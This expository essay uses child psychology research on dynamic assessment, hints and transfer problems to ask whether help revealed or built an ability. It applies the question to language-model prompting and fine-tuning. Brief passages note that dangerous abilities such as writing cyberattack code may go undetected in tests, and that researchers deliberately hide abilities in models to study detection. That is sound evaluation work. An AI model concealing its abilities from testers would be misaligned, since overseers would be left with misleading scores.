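# Transfer tasks as a test of whether help revealed an ability or built it

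## What is the difference between revealing an ability and building one?

A transfer task is a problem given to someone who has had help with a different problem, to test whether the help also improves their performance on the new one. Educational psychologists have used such tasks with children for decades. The same idea applies to language models, the computer programs behind chatbots, which may fail a task at first and then succeed after a better-worded request or a little extra training. In both cases, the tester wants to know whether the help revealed an existing ability or built a new one.

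An examiner tells Nina, an imaginary kindergartener, that three ducks are on a pond and four more arrive, then asks how many there are now. Nina says five. The examiner points to a box of plastic tokens on the table and suggests that she use them to work it out. Nina puts down three tokens, then four more, counts them all and says seven. The examiner then gives her some new problems and makes no more suggestions.

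The scene roughly follows a real study. In *Learning Mathematics in the Zone of Proximal Development*, Ferrara (1987) gave kindergarteners single-digit addition problems told as short stories with toy props. The children learned to solve some of them by counting tokens, with hints whenever they got stuck, and then went on to problems that differed from the ones they had learned.

### Supplied, revealed or built

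Nina's success may have been *supplied*, meaning that it came from the help itself and ends when the examiner withdraws that help. This is most plausible if the examiner did more than point at the box. Suppose the examiner had counted out three tokens and then four, pushed them together and asked how many there were. Nina would only have had to count seven objects, because the examiner would have done the part that made it an addition problem. On the next problem, with nobody to set out the tokens, she would go back to guessing.

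The hint may instead have *revealed* an ability that Nina already had but wasn't using. Plenty of five-year-olds work out for themselves that they can add by laying out both groups and counting everything from one. Nina may do this at home with grapes, but not have realised that the examiner would allow it, or that a question about ducks was a question about counting. Ferrara's thesis gives some reason to take this seriously. In a preliminary study of preschoolers' counting, Ferrara found signs of three kinds of knowledge beneath a general counting factor: knowing the number words in order, knowing how to tag objects as one counts them, and knowing which situations call for counting and what the count is for. Together these factors accounted for a little over half of the variation in the children's scores, so the division is rough. But it allows for a child who can recite the numbers and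 tag objects well and still not see that the question about ducks calls for counting.

The remaining possibility is that the help *built* the ability, which was absent before. Nina may have been able to count a single row of objects, but had no procedure for joining two groups and had not known that one count could cover both. Putting down the tokens would then have given her that procedure.

| Explanation | Could Nina add before the hint? | Can she add afterwards, alone? |
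|---|---|---|
| Supplied | No | No |
| Revealed | Yes, though she did not show it | Yes |
| Built | No | Yes |

New problems test the right-hand column directly, so they are better at ruling out supplied success than at telling a revealed ability from a built one. The middle column concerns an earlier moment, and the only record of that moment is one wrong answer, which Nina could have given in any of the three cases.

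### The practice and the idea behind it

In this kind of testing, which psychologists call *dynamic assessment*, the examiner gives help during the test and measures how the person responds to it. In an ordinary test, the examiner would have marked Nina's "five" wrong and moved on. According to Poehner's *Dynamic Assessment* (2011), the many versions of the practice share the premise that what learners do alone shows only part of what they can do. The most common format is a test, then a session of help, then a retest with the same or parallel problems.

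The practice grew out of the *zone of proximal development*, an idea of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934). Simply Psychology's *Zone of Proximal Development* quotes its definition as the distance between the level a child reaches when solving problems independently and the level the child reaches with an adult's guidance or together with more capable peers. Two children may both fail the duck problem alone, but one may need only a single hint while the other needs to see the whole solution. Vygotsky thought this difference was worth measuring, and Poehner reports that he argued from data that the zone predicted later school performance better than IQ scores did. But the definition only compares two performances, so it doesn't settle whether a child does better with help by using an ability they already had or by acquiring a new one.

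### Hints, retests and new problems

Nina can provide an example of each of the terms that the rest of the subject depends on.

| Term | Meaning | Nina's example |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Help that the examiner gives during the test, from a nudge to a full demonstration | "Could you use the tokens?" |
| Unaided retest | The failed problem, or a close parallel, again without help | Three ducks are on the pond and four more arrive |
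| Maintenance task | A later problem of the same kind as the practised ones, without teaching | A week later: two apples are in a bowl and someone adds six |
| Near transfer | Success on a problem that differs slightly from the practised ones | Two red cars, three blue cars and one green car: how many cars? |
| Far transfer | Success on a problem that differs greatly in content, setting, time or required method | Three ducks are on the pond, some more arrive, and now there are seven: how many arrived? |

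The problems get progressively harder. On the retest, Nina may just remember that the answer was seven. The apple problem uses new numbers, so she can't rely on remembering the answer, but the routine she used with the ducks still works unchanged. The car problem has one more group than she has practised, so she has to extend the routine. On the last duck problem, the routine gives the wrong answer. A child who has learned only to put out tokens for both numbers and count them all will put out three, then seven, and answer ten.

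The examiner also has to decide what counts as "unaided". The tokens are still on the table. If the help was the suggestion to use them, Nina is now working alone. If the help was the tokens themselves, the examiner has to take them away, and may then find that Nina uses her fingers. Ferrara handled this in stages. Children could have hints on the transfer problems too, and Ferrara measured how many each child needed, with fewer hints meaning better transfer. In a final phase, the children went back to the original kind of problem and solved it without hints, as they had tried to do in the opening phase.

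### The same question about a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Training on an enormous amount of writing sets its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. Here, the *base model* means the model as it was before the prompting or training under study.

A *prompt* is the text that a user gives the model, and it is the closest equivalent to a hint. For example, a model might get a six-step word problem wrong, then get it right when the user adds a line telling it to write out each step before answering. *Fine-tuning* is more like a course of lessons. It trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples or rewards, perhaps a thousand worked word problems, and changes the model's weights. A *held-out task* is one that the tester has kept out of the examples or rewards. It corresponds to the new problems that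 Nina faces alone.

All three explanations apply here too. If the prompt contains the worked solution, the model may only be copying a number from it, in which case the prompt supplied the success. If the base model could already chain six steps together but tended to answer immediately, the added line revealed the ability. A thousand worked problems may have built an ability to chain steps that the base model lacked. Researchers use the word *elicitation* for getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting or light training. Whether a particular case counts as elicitation is often disputed.

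The comparison with Nina is inexact in places. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so retesting the model without the prompt just repeats the original test. Testers learn more by keeping the prompt, if it is a general one, and changing the problems. They can also save a copy of the base model and keep examining it after fine-tuning, with as many different prompts as they like, whereas nobody can re-examine Nina as she was before the hint.

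### Why the answer matters

The answer affects what to teach a child next. If the examiner did the work for Nina, she still needs to learn to add, probably starting with how to join two groups. If the hint revealed an ability, lessons in counting tokens would waste her time, and she would benefit more from practice at recognizing which questions call for counting. If the hint built the ability, she has had it for only a few minutes, so a sensible teacher would give her more problems of the same sort and check again in a week.

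Psychologists have not always offered such a specific diagnosis. According to Brown and Campione (1985), in *Psychological theory and the study of learning disabilities*, traditional theorists looked for global processes common to most mental tasks, and these were far removed from what children do in school subjects. Dynamic assessment can also be too general. Poehner reports a complaint from Carol Lidz, a psychologist in the field, that teachers who are told a pupil has more potential than the daily work shows get little help in bringing it out. "Nina has potential" is true whether the hint revealed her ability to add or built it, but the two cases call for different lessons.

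There is some evidence that teachers can learn something from how a child handles new problems that other measures miss. Ferrara measured how much kindergarteners' unaided scores improved from the opening phase to the final one, adjusting for their starting scores. IQ and background knowledge of counting together accounted for up to 37 per cent of the variation in improvement. Transfer efficiency, meaning how few hints a child needed on the transfer problems, accounted for a further 32 per cent. This correlation does not show whether help revealed an ability or built one, because a child may need few hints on a new problem either from having known the method all along or from learning quickly.

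With a language model, the practical concern is usually how much effort and money it takes to get an ability. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can write working code for a cyberattack, and the model fails. If the model lacks the ability, anyone who wants it has to build it, which may take expertise, data and a lot of computing. If the model has the ability but the ordinary test didn't reveal it, an outsider with a clever prompt or a few examples might bring it out in an afternoon, and the developer will have released the model because of a misleading score. The difference also matters for abilities that people want, because a company wastes money if it pays for a large training run to teach a skill the model already had.

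The distinction is only a guide to how much effort it takes to produce the ability. If fifty examples are enough to build a dangerous ability from nothing, the developer has about as much reason to worry as if the model had had the ability from the start.

### Mixed cases

A single hint can both reveal an ability and build one. Perhaps Nina already knew how to lay out two groups and count them all, and the examiner's suggestion revealed it. As she does this, she notices that she doesn't need to count the first three again, and continues with four, five, six, seven. Counting on from the first number is a new procedure for her that nobody showed her. The examiner may also supply part of her success by setting out the first group of tokens when she hesitates.

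One common form of dynamic assessment uses *graduated prompts*, a fixed series of hints that runs from general to explicit. Lecture slides from Temple University describe it as a method with hints and no direct teaching. That may accurately describe what the examiner intends, but the child may still learn from the hints, especially the later ones, which come close to showing the solution.

If help with the earlier items improves a child's performance on the later ones, Vygotsky's followers would say the procedure is working as intended. In Poehner's account, assessment and teaching are one activity, and an examiner comes to understand an ability fully by trying to change it. But the same improvement is a nuisance for someone who wants to know what Nina could do before the test began, because the test has changed the ability it was meant to measure.

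Revealing an ability is hard to distinguish from building one partly because "ability" can refer to more than one skill in the same task. Before the hint, Nina could almost certainly count seven objects, but perhaps she could not add three and four by counting. If so, the hint that helped her succeed with the tokens would have revealed an ability to count and built an ability to add. Anyone who says that the hint revealed an ability therefore has to say which one. Similarly, the model may have been able to do every step of its six-step problems before fine-tuning but unable to combine them.

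## What can be concluded when unaided success follows a little help?

Psychologists who studied children's memory in the 1960s and 1970s faced a version of Nina's problem. A young child does badly at remembering a row of pictures, then does better after an adult suggests a way of remembering them. The psychologists devised rules for deciding whether the child had known the method all along. Those rules are a good place to start, partly because they don't fully distinguish an ability that help revealed from one that help built.

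### Children who could rehearse but didn't

The method they studied most was rehearsal, or saying the items over to oneself. In 1966 the American psychologist John Flavell and two colleagues looked for the age at which children start doing it. *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)* (2021), by Elliott, Morey and colleagues, describes the experiment. Sixty children from kindergarten, second grade and fifth grade looked at seven pictures of things such as an owl, a comb and a pipe. The experimenter pointed to some of the pictures in turn, and the child then had to point to the same ones in the same order. On some trials the child first waited fifteen seconds, wearing a "space helmet" with the visor down. Another experimenter, who had practised lip-reading and couldn't see the pictures, watched the child's mouth. The five-year-olds almost never said or mouthed the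 names, while older children did so more often.

Flavell distinguished two problems a child might have here. A child with a *production deficiency* can use the strategy and would benefit from it, but doesn't use it unprompted. A child with a *mediation deficiency* gets no benefit from the strategy even while using it, so saying "owl, comb, pipe" over and over doesn't improve the child's pointing. The name comes from the idea that the words mediate between seeing the pictures and remembering them.

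In *Spontaneous and Induced Verbal Rehearsal in a Recall Task* (1967), Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell tested which deficiency the non-rehearsers had, using the same kind of picture task with first graders. Elliott and colleagues give the sample as 89 children from around St. Paul, Minnesota. The experimenters picked out children who regularly rehearsed and children who hardly ever did, and the rehearsers remembered more. They then told the non-rehearsers to say the names over to themselves while they waited. The non-rehearsers needed very little instruction to do this, and their recall rose to about the level of the children who had rehearsed unprompted. In the last few trials the children could choose whether to rehearse, and more than half of those who had just learned to rehearse stopped.

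The rise in recall is good evidence against a mediation deficiency, at least for this strategy and this age, because rehearsal worked as soon as the children used it. A thesis on younger children, *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children*, similarly reports that preschoolers recalled more of the pictures when the experimenter got them to mouth the words during a rehearsal period.

The relapse is harder to interpret. The experimenter supplied only the decision to rehearse, and the children did everything else, including the rehearsing. Yet if we count only unaided success, the children who stopped rehearsing look like cases of supplied success, since their better performance presumably ended when the instruction did.

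*Learning to Learn* (Brown, Campione and Day, 1980) reports a much longer relapse among children with mild intellectual disabilities. The children studied a list of pictures one and a half times as long as they could normally remember, and rang a bell when they felt ready for a test. Some learned to rehearse the pictures in threes, and others learned to guess each picture before uncovering it. The younger group, aged about nine, improved while the experimenter reminded them to use the method and fell back when the reminders stopped. A year later, they were tested for two days without reminders and did no better than before the training. On the third day, the experimenter mentioned that in this game they used to repeat the names, or guess them before uncovering the pictures, and their accuracy rose from 60 per cent to 90. It fell back to 60 on a last test without the reminder.

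If testing had ended after the second day, the results would have wrongly suggested that nothing was left of the training. The children had needed whole training sessions the first time, and one sentence is very little teaching by comparison, so they had probably kept the method for a year without using it.

### What a training study can and can't show

Researchers turned Flavell's distinction into a standard procedure, which Brown and DeLoache summarize in *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation* (1977). The researcher finds children who don't use a strategy, trains them to use it, and sees whether they improve. If they do, they had a production deficiency; if not, they had a mediation deficiency. Nearly all the children improved, so mediation deficiencies were rarely documented, though Brown and DeLoache suspected this was because researchers had tried so few strategies.

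The term "production deficiency" covers two of the three explanations of assisted success. Suppose one child already rehearses telephone numbers at home but hasn't thought of doing the same with pictures. Another has never rehearsed anything and learns how during the training. Both fail at first and improve after training, so both count as production deficient, even though the training revealed an ability in the first child and built one in the second. The psychologists of the time could accept this because they were asking whether the strategy would help a young child at all.

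Brown and Campione (1979) addressed the broader problem in a report, *Permissible inferences from the outcome of training studies in cognitive development research*, and much of the material needed for an answer appears in other work of the same period. The inferences to examine are those from success, from failure and from transfer.

Success after training is hard to interpret, because training may teach the strategy but also gets the child's attention and perhaps makes the child try harder. Cole and Means (1981), in *Comparative Studies of How People Think*, therefore want a measure of the strategy that is separate from the score, and they describe a 1973 experiment that had one. Brown, Campione and two colleagues showed adolescents with intellectual disabilities four pictures in turn, one each from the categories food, animals, clothing and vehicles, and then asked something like "What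 was the last food you saw?" Rehearsing the current four pictures works equally well however many foods there are in the whole set, whereas searching memory for all the foods seen so far works less well with six possible foods than with two. Untrained participants did get worse as the number grew. After four days of training in rehearsal, and with reminders to continue, the trained participants were more accurate overall, and the number no longer made any difference. Extra effort alone would not obviously produce that pattern, so they were very probably rehearsing. The pattern doesn't show whether they could have done so before the training.

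Failure after training is an even weaker basis for a conclusion, because the training may have been the wrong kind. Brown and DeLoache's example is a series of studies by Robert Siegler, in which children predicted which side of a balance scale would go down. Beginners consider only the number of weights on each side and ignore how far the weights are from the middle. Siegler took five- and eight-year-olds who were all at this stage and gave some of them practice with problems two steps ahead of them, in which one side had more weight and the other had its weights farther out. The eight-year-olds improved and the five-year-olds didn't. Siegler found that the five-year-olds weren't taking in the distances at all. Once they had practised noticing distance, they too got some benefit from the harder problems, so their earlier failure didn't show that they were unable to learn from them.

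Brown and Campione (1977), in *Memory Strategies in Learning*, judge training by three criteria: it should improve both the score and the activity behind it, the improvement should last, and it should transfer to similar situations where the activity would be useful. Training in early studies usually met the first criterion, and longer training could produce effects that lasted for months or years. But children rarely used the trained activity flexibly in new situations, and Brown and DeLoache doubted that training without transfer had changed how the child understood memory problems at all.

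So transfer is evidence that the child has something more general than the routine in the lesson. It doesn't tell us where the child got it. But the rarity of transfer is itself useful information. If weeks of patient teaching seldom produce flexible use of a simple strategy, then a child who uses one flexibly after a single hint is unlikely to have got all of that from the hint. (Many of these studies were of young or slow-learning children, and others may build general skills more easily.)

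### Small hints and wide transfer

Suppose Nina is told only to use the tokens, and a few minutes later she solves the far-transfer problem alone, working out how many ducks arrived. The hint contained nothing about missing numbers, or even about how to add three and four. The simplest explanation is that she could already do most of this and the hint got her to start.

Now suppose that Nina had spent a month of mornings with a teacher who used tokens, fingers and drawings, and who covered problems with the missing number in every position. If she gave the same answer to the duck problem, we could no longer infer much from it about what she could do before the lessons, because they could have taught her how to solve it.

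The argument assumes that a learner can't get much more out of help than the helper put in. This is often reasonable, but not always true. A child who has nearly all the pieces of a procedure may need only one hint to put them together, and can then have a new ability that works on many kinds of problems. Wide transfer from a small hint should therefore make us more confident, but not certain, that the help revealed an existing ability.

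The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the increase should be. It starts by treating the three explanations of Nina's hinted success as equally likely.

| | Supplied | Revealed | Built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of unaided success | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability after unaided success | 6% | 50% | 44% |
| Chance of far transfer, given unaided success | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
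| Probability after far transfer as well | 1% | 72% | 27% |

Updating the probabilities means multiplying each one by the chance of the observed result under that explanation, then dividing by the total so that they add up to one. For unaided success, the products are 0.033, 0.3 and 0.267, which add up to 0.6, so the updated probabilities are 6, 50 and 44 per cent.

The chance of unaided success isn't zero under "supplied" because Nina might guess correctly or remember an answer. It is slightly lower under "built" than under "revealed" because an ability she gained five minutes ago may be unreliable. The chance of far transfer is 0.7 if Nina had the ability all along but only 0.3 if she has just acquired it from one suggestion, which reflects the argument about small hints.

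Unaided success lowers the probability of "supplied" from 33 per cent to 6. It barely separates "revealed" from "built", because its probability is 0.9 under the first and 0.8 under the second. Far transfer separates them better, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Together, the two results favour "revealed" over "supplied" by a factor of 126, but over "built" by a factor of only about 2.6.

If Nina has had the month of lessons instead, far transfer is much less surprising under "built". Setting its probability to 0.65 and changing nothing else puts the three explanations near 0, 55 and 45 per cent, even though Nina's performance is the same. After a rich lesson, far transfer leaves a tester about as uncertain between "revealed" and "built" as unaided success did.

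A factor of 2.6 is also small enough that two reasonable people who start with different probabilities can still disagree after watching the same test. A teacher who initially gave "built" 60 per cent, and the other two explanations 20 per cent each, would still lean slightly towards "built" after the small hint and both results, by about 53 per cent to 46. To reach a firmer conclusion, a tester needs either better grounds for the starting probabilities or results whose likelihood differs more between the explanations.

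### Controls that sharpen the test

The easiest improvement is a better pretest, because the only evidence from before the help is Nina's one wrong answer. A fair pretest explains the task, makes clear what she may use, and gives her several tries at differently worded problems.

Research on rehearsal gives a reason to be cautious about a short pretest, which may miss an ability the child already has. Elliott and colleagues repeated Flavell's 1966 experiment in 17 laboratories, and substantial proportions of their five- and six-year-olds said the names aloud at least some of the time, whereas the original five-year-olds almost never did. Part of the difference may be that children now often go to preschool. But the new version also gave each child two lists of each length instead of one, which gave researchers more chances to observe rehearsal. Cole and Means also point out that an observer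 can miss silent rehearsal, so a child who doesn't say the words aloud may still be rehearsing.

A good pretest also shows what the child does instead. Brown and DeLoache complain that the usual memory experiment recorded only the absence of the desired strategy, and so gave no information about the children who lacked it. Siegler, by contrast, chose balance problems on which children following different rules would make different mistakes, and could match 107 of 120 girls to a particular rule. If a child consistently predicts that the side with more weights will go down, even when that is wrong, this is much stronger evidence that the child lacks the better rule than a low score alone.

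A pretest can change the conclusion considerably, as the illustrative numbers show. Suppose Nina had failed a whole set of fair problems before the hint, and that a child with the ability would fail them all one time in five, and a child without it would always do so. If the probabilities were equal before the pretest and the figures for the small hint stay the same, then after unaided success and far transfer the probability is 34 per cent that the hint revealed the ability and 65 per cent that it built it. Anyone with good evidence that the ability was missing has to accept that Nina was very close to having it and that one suggestion was enough to build it, odd as that may seem.

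The figure of 0.3, for far transfer when a small hint has built the ability, was a guess, but a comparison group can replace it with a measurement. Researchers can give the same hint to children known to lack the ability and count how many of those who learn to add from it go on to solve the far problems. If only one in ten does, the figure drops to 0.1, and the probability that the hint revealed an ability Nina already had, given her results, is 88 per cent.

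In practice it is easier to find children who lack a prerequisite, such as being able to count seven objects reliably. If the hint works even for them, it must be teaching a good deal or doing the task for them. If it doesn't, it may still teach children who have the prerequisite but can't yet add. Siegler's eight-year-olds learned from problems that did nothing for the five-year-olds, although all of them had started with the same simple rule. The older children apparently had a prerequisite for the better rule, but not the rule itself. The ideal comparison group has every prerequisite and lacks only the ability, but picking out such children requires already knowing who has the ability, which is what the test is supposed to settle. Researchers who work with language models can avoid this problem by deliberately hiding an ability in a model, so that they know the answer in advance.

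Skilled learners are also a useful comparison group, and Cole and Means regret that training studies so often leave them out. If the training also improves the performance of people who were already good at the task, it may be teaching something they didn't ordinarily do, rather than just giving the weaker group what the stronger group has.

The argument from small hints depends on how much help the child got, so the examiner should measure the help and not just describe it as "a prompt". Corsini, Pick and Flavell (1968), in *Production Deficiency of Nonverbal Mediators in Young Children*, compared two strengths of suggestion with 40 kindergarteners and 40 first graders, on a task where some non-verbal aid to memory was available. Kindergarteners needed the stronger suggestion to produce the aid. Collier, in *The Role of Feedback in Mnemonic Strategy Training*, varied the help more finely,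 using the training procedure of Keeney and colleagues with 84 children who didn't consistently rehearse. The children got no feedback, simple feedback or feedback about causes, and some in each group were also given a reason for rehearsing at the start. With graduated prompts, the examiner can count the hints, and some researchers measure the help given to a language model in bits.

Even a short hint, such as "Put out both groups and count them all", can contain a complete method for adding. Cole and Means report a distinction from the psychologist William Rohwer between *prosthetic* help, which gives the learner the product of a strategy, and *catalytic* help, which only gets the learner to use the strategy. If someone has to remember that "soap" goes with "jacket", prosthetic help would be a ready-made sentence in which the soap is hiding under the jacket, and catalytic help would be the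 instruction to make up a sentence. Rohwer advises trying catalytic help wherever prosthetic help has worked. If the instruction alone is enough, the learner can do the part that the ready-made sentence had supplied.

The help must also not contain the solution to the transfer problems, or success on them is just more of the practised task. In Brown, Campione and Day's older children, who were about eleven, training raised recall of the picture lists from 58 per cent to nearly perfect. When the children then studied short stories, they recalled more, spent longer studying and tested themselves more often than two control groups. Studying stories is very different from memorising pictures in windows, but the training had included explicit practice in checking whether one is ready for a test, which was the main skill the stories required. The children had also been trained earlier to recall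 the gist of a passage. Because the teaching was so good, the transfer can't show that the children had the ability beforehand.

The opposite mistake is to choose transfer problems that don't need the ability. Kramer and Engle (1981), in *Teaching Awareness of Strategic Behavior in Combination with Strategy Training*, taught half of 80 children to rehearse pictures in groups of four. On new lists of twenty pictures, the trained children recalled about ten and the others about eight. One of the transfer tasks was a recognition test, in which the children had to tell twenty old pictures from twenty new ones. Training made no significant difference to the scores, but every group averaged between 36 and 39 out of 40. The lack of a difference is not surprising, because the scores had little room to improve and children do well on this kind of task without any strategy. Kramer and Engle also used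 a better measure, which was how long children spent on each picture. They found some evidence that children who had learned both to rehearse and why rehearsal is useful were more likely to carry the strategy over to this task, even though their scores didn't show it.

Finally, the examiner should retest the child later. A week's delay rules out remembered answers and routines that the child was only imitating. It is less good at separating revealed abilities from built ones, because children also stop using methods they have had for a long time, as the nine-year-olds with the picture lists did. If a child fails the delayed retest, it's worth ending with a mild reminder to see whether the ability is still there.

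Children go on learning at home and at school before a delayed test, so an untrained group has to take it too, as Kramer and Engle's did. Some children also drop out over a long study, and Cole and Means warn that these may be the ones who found the training hardest. If so, the results of the remaining children will make the training look more effective than it was.

### If ability is a matter of degree

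The reasoning so far assumes that Nina either could or couldn't add before the hint. One might object that children get better at things gradually, so there may be no definite answer to whether she already had the ability.

Research on rehearsal gives this objection a lot of support. AuBuchon, Elliott and colleagues (2022) went back to the data from the 17 laboratories, with 934 children aged five to ten, and looked at how quickly each child could name pictures in a separate task. Between the ages of five and seven, this speed predicted whether a child would name the pictures spontaneously in the memory task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that rehearsal may be hardly worth the trouble for a child who needs most of the available two seconds to find the word "owl". Such a child falls somewhere between being unable to rehearse and simply neglecting to do it. Brown and DeLoache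 also describe work by Ornstein and Naus in which children passed through an intermediate stage, going from no rehearsal to repeating one item at a time, and then to repeating the growing list.

Whether a child can do something may also depend on what else the child is doing. Cole and Means describe research by Resnick and Glaser on teaching children to carry in addition with wooden blocks. The children learned to swap ten single cubes for one bar of ten, and did it well when that was the whole task. When they also had to write down the numbers, they would take away the ten cubes and forget to add the bar.

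I don't think even careful testing will give a yes or no answer in such cases. But we can still distinguish revealing from building by measuring both how well the child usually does and how well the child can do with a few brief reminders and nothing else to attend to. For the nine-year-olds, a year after their training, these figures were 60 and 90 per cent. Help reveals an ability to the extent that it raises the usual figure towards a best figure that was already high, and builds an ability to the extent that it raises the best figure. The same lesson can do some of each, and an examiner can measure how much.

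To tell whether help revealed an ability or built it, the examiner has to measure the best performance before the help as well as after it. The report on the nine-year-olds gives only their unprompted performance before training. Suppose someone had told them at the outset to try repeating the names. If they had immediately scored 90 per cent, the training revealed an ability they already had, but if they had stayed at 60 per cent, the training built one.

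The examiner must also decide which reminders to allow. With no limit, almost any child could reach a high score before the "real" help began, because the reminders would have turned into lessons. An examiner who allows one sentence and an examiner who allows ten worked examples may classify the same child differently without either being wrong about the child, because they set different limits. Anyone who claims that help revealed an ability should therefore say how much prompting the examiner allowed before the help began.

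## How do dynamic assessments test whether hinted success carries over?

In the early 1980s, Joseph Campione, Ann Brown and Roberta Ferrara at the University of Illinois scored children by the number of graduated prompts they needed, first while learning one kind of problem and then while trying problems that were less and less like it. Poehner (2008), in *Prevailing Models of Dynamic Assessment*, compares several schools of dynamic assessment and treats these transfer problems as the Illinois group's distinctive contribution.

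Without transfer problems, an examiner must rely on a retest. The psychologist Milton Budoff, for example, gave children a standard reasoning test, trained them on it and tested them again. He called the children who improved "gainers" and took their improvement as a sign of learning potential. But the training made the test familiar and also taught strategies for solving it, so either could have caused a gain.

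Budoff also complained that when examiners improvise their help, nobody can tell the examiner's contribution from the student's understanding. The Illinois group avoided this by scripting the hints. Every child who gets stuck hears the same hints in the same order, so children's hint counts can be compared. But an examiner with a script can't do much about a difficulty that nobody foresaw.

### From pretest to post-test

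The full procedure starts with an unaided pretest. The child then learns to solve a few kinds of problem, getting a hint after each wrong answer, until they reach a fixed criterion, such as solving two problems in a row without a hint. Next, the child works on maintenance and transfer problems, with hints still available. Finally, the child takes an unaided post-test on the same kinds of problem as the pretest.

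Letter series are a convenient example, and the Illinois group used them with schoolchildren, though the problems and hints here are invented. The child has to continue this series:

C P D Q E R F S _ _

The answer is G T, because the series alternates between two alphabetical runs, C, D, E, F and P, Q, R, S. After each wrong answer, the child hears the next hint and tries again.

| | Hint | What it gives away |
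|---|---|---|
| 1 | "That isn't right. Have another look." | Only that the last answer was wrong |
| 2 | "Could there be two patterns here, taking turns?" | That there are two runs |
| 3 | "Read out every other letter, starting with C." | How to separate them |
| 4 | "C, D, E, F goes up the alphabet. Now start from P." | The rule for one run |
| 5 | "G comes after F and T comes after S, so it's G T." | The whole answer |

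If the child succeeds after the first hint, the examiner has said nothing about how the series works, so the child either could already solve it or made a lucky guess on the second attempt. If the child succeeds only after the fifth hint, the success came entirely from the examiner. The hints in between are harder to classify, because "two patterns, taking turns" might remind one child of something familiar and give another a new idea.

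An early version of a German test, by Jürgen Guthke's group in Leipzig, offered only one hint. According to Poehner, the examiner asked the child to think again and, if that didn't work, showed the solution and moved on. The group later expanded this to five hints, the last of which gave the answer and explained it. In one variation, the examiner also asks the child to state the rule after every correct answer, which is an easy way to catch lucky guesses.

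To meet the criterion at the end of the learning phase, a child must solve two new series in a row without anyone saying anything. This removes most of the remaining worry that the examiner supplied the answers, and a child would be very unlikely to guess both.

Then the problems begin to change. Suppose the child has practised series in which both runs go forward, like the one above, and series in which one run repeats a single letter, like B K C K D K E K.

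| Kind of problem | What is different | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Only the letters | H M I N J O K P _ _ | L Q |
| Near transfer | Familiar rules in a new combination | B K T C K U D K V _ _ _ | E K W |
| Far transfer | A new but related rule as well as the familiar ones | D T E S F R G Q _ _ | H P |
| Very far transfer | More complex again | In a code, PIN becomes QHO and BOX becomes CNY. What does MUG become? | NTH |

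The near problem has three runs, and the middle one repeats. In the far problem, the second run goes backwards through the alphabet, which the child has never practised. The code also goes both forwards and backwards, but it doesn't look like a series to be continued. It replaces the first letter of a word with the next letter of the alphabet, the second with the previous one and the third with the next.

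The descriptions in the second column follow definitions the Illinois group published in 1984, which Poehner quotes. Under these definitions, a problem's distance from the practised ones depends on the rules needed to solve it. A child can therefore meet a "far" problem in the same room, with the same examiner, a few minutes after a practised one. Whether such a problem should count as far is a separate question about how to measure distance.

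### What the hint count measures

The examiner adds up the hints, and a low total on the transfer problems means efficient transfer. The results below are invented. Three children each did three problems of each kind, with up to five hints per problem, so the highest possible total for each kind of transfer problem is 15.

| | Hints needed to reach the criterion | Maintenance | Near | Far | Very far |
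|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tess | 12 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Omar | 12 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Ruth | 31 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Tess and Omar needed the same amount of help to learn, but Omar needed far more than Tess once the problems changed. Ruth learned slowly but then did about as well as Tess on the changed problems. A single score would hide these differences, so the Illinois group profiled each child on two dimensions: how quickly the child learned and how far the learning extended.

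If Tess needed one hint on each of the three far problems, she would have failed all three without hints, and Omar might have too. Both would then have scored zero, because an unaided problem is marked only pass or fail. The hinted version shows that Tess was close to solving the problems alone and Omar wasn't.

Even adults often need a small hint before they can apply a solution they already know to a new problem. *Learning, Remembering, and Understanding* (Brown, Bransford and colleagues, 1982) describes an experiment by Gick and Holyoak in which college students solved a puzzle about destroying a tumour. A ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue on the way, so the doctor has to send several weak rays from different directions that meet at the tumour. The students then read about a general who wants to attack a fortress but can't send a large force down any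 one of the guarded roads, and so has to split the army into groups that meet at the fortress. Without a hint to use the first problem, not many students transferred the solution. An unaided test would not distinguish students who needed the hint from people who had never seen the tumour problem, but the first or second hint on a graduated list probably would.

The total number of hints doesn't show what kind of help a child needed. Five hints could mean that a child needed one "have another look" on each of five problems, or that the child needed the whole answer to one problem and solved the other four alone. For this reason, Guthke's group reported more than a score, including the kinds of error each person made and the kinds of help that worked best.

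The hint count also depends on more than the practised rule. Tess may have needed few hints on the far problems because she can say the alphabet backwards or is good at puzzles in general. To find out how much the lesson contributed, an examiner would have to give the same far problems and hints to similar children who had skipped the learning phase. If those children needed 11 hints on average, Omar's 10 would be almost no evidence of carry-over, but Tess's 3 would be quite good evidence.

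### Why everyone reaches the same criterion first

If all the children had the same lesson instead, some would learn more than others. Those who learned less would do worse on new problems, and it would be hard to tell whether they were bad at applying what they knew or just had less to apply.

A training study by Day (1980), described by Brown and colleagues, shows how large the first problem can be. Day taught rules for summarising a text to junior college students of differing ability, who had not differed in their use of the harder rules beforehand. Average and poor writers made about equal progress in replacing a list of examples with a general term. On the hardest rule, making up a topic sentence when the text doesn't have one, the average writers improved more than the poor ones. Students taking remedial courses in both reading and writing did not improve at all. If Day had then set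 a new task that needed topic sentences, this last group would have failed it because they had not learned the rule, so their failure would not have been evidence about transfer.

The Illinois procedure continues the lesson until each child reaches the criterion, so any later differences should reflect how the children use the rule rather than whether they learned it.

That reasoning has a gap, which Brown and colleagues themselves point out. They describe a student who prepared for a statistics exam by solving every problem on the study sheets. The student had been choosing each formula by the chapter the problem came from, and failed badly when a friend cut out the problems and shuffled them. They also imagine two groups of children who can all calculate the areas of squares and triangles, one using memorised formulas and the other understanding why the formulas work. If the second group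 does better on a parallelogram, it may have transferred its learning farther, or it may have learned something different in the first place.

Similarly, Omar and Tess can both continue a practised series, but Omar may have learned to say every other letter and then go up by one, while Tess may have learned to look for separate patterns and work out the rule for each. Training them to the same criterion makes their performance equal only on the problems it contains. An examiner can narrow the gap in what they have learned by mixing the kinds of practised problem before deciding that they have met the criterion, as the friend did with the study sheets.

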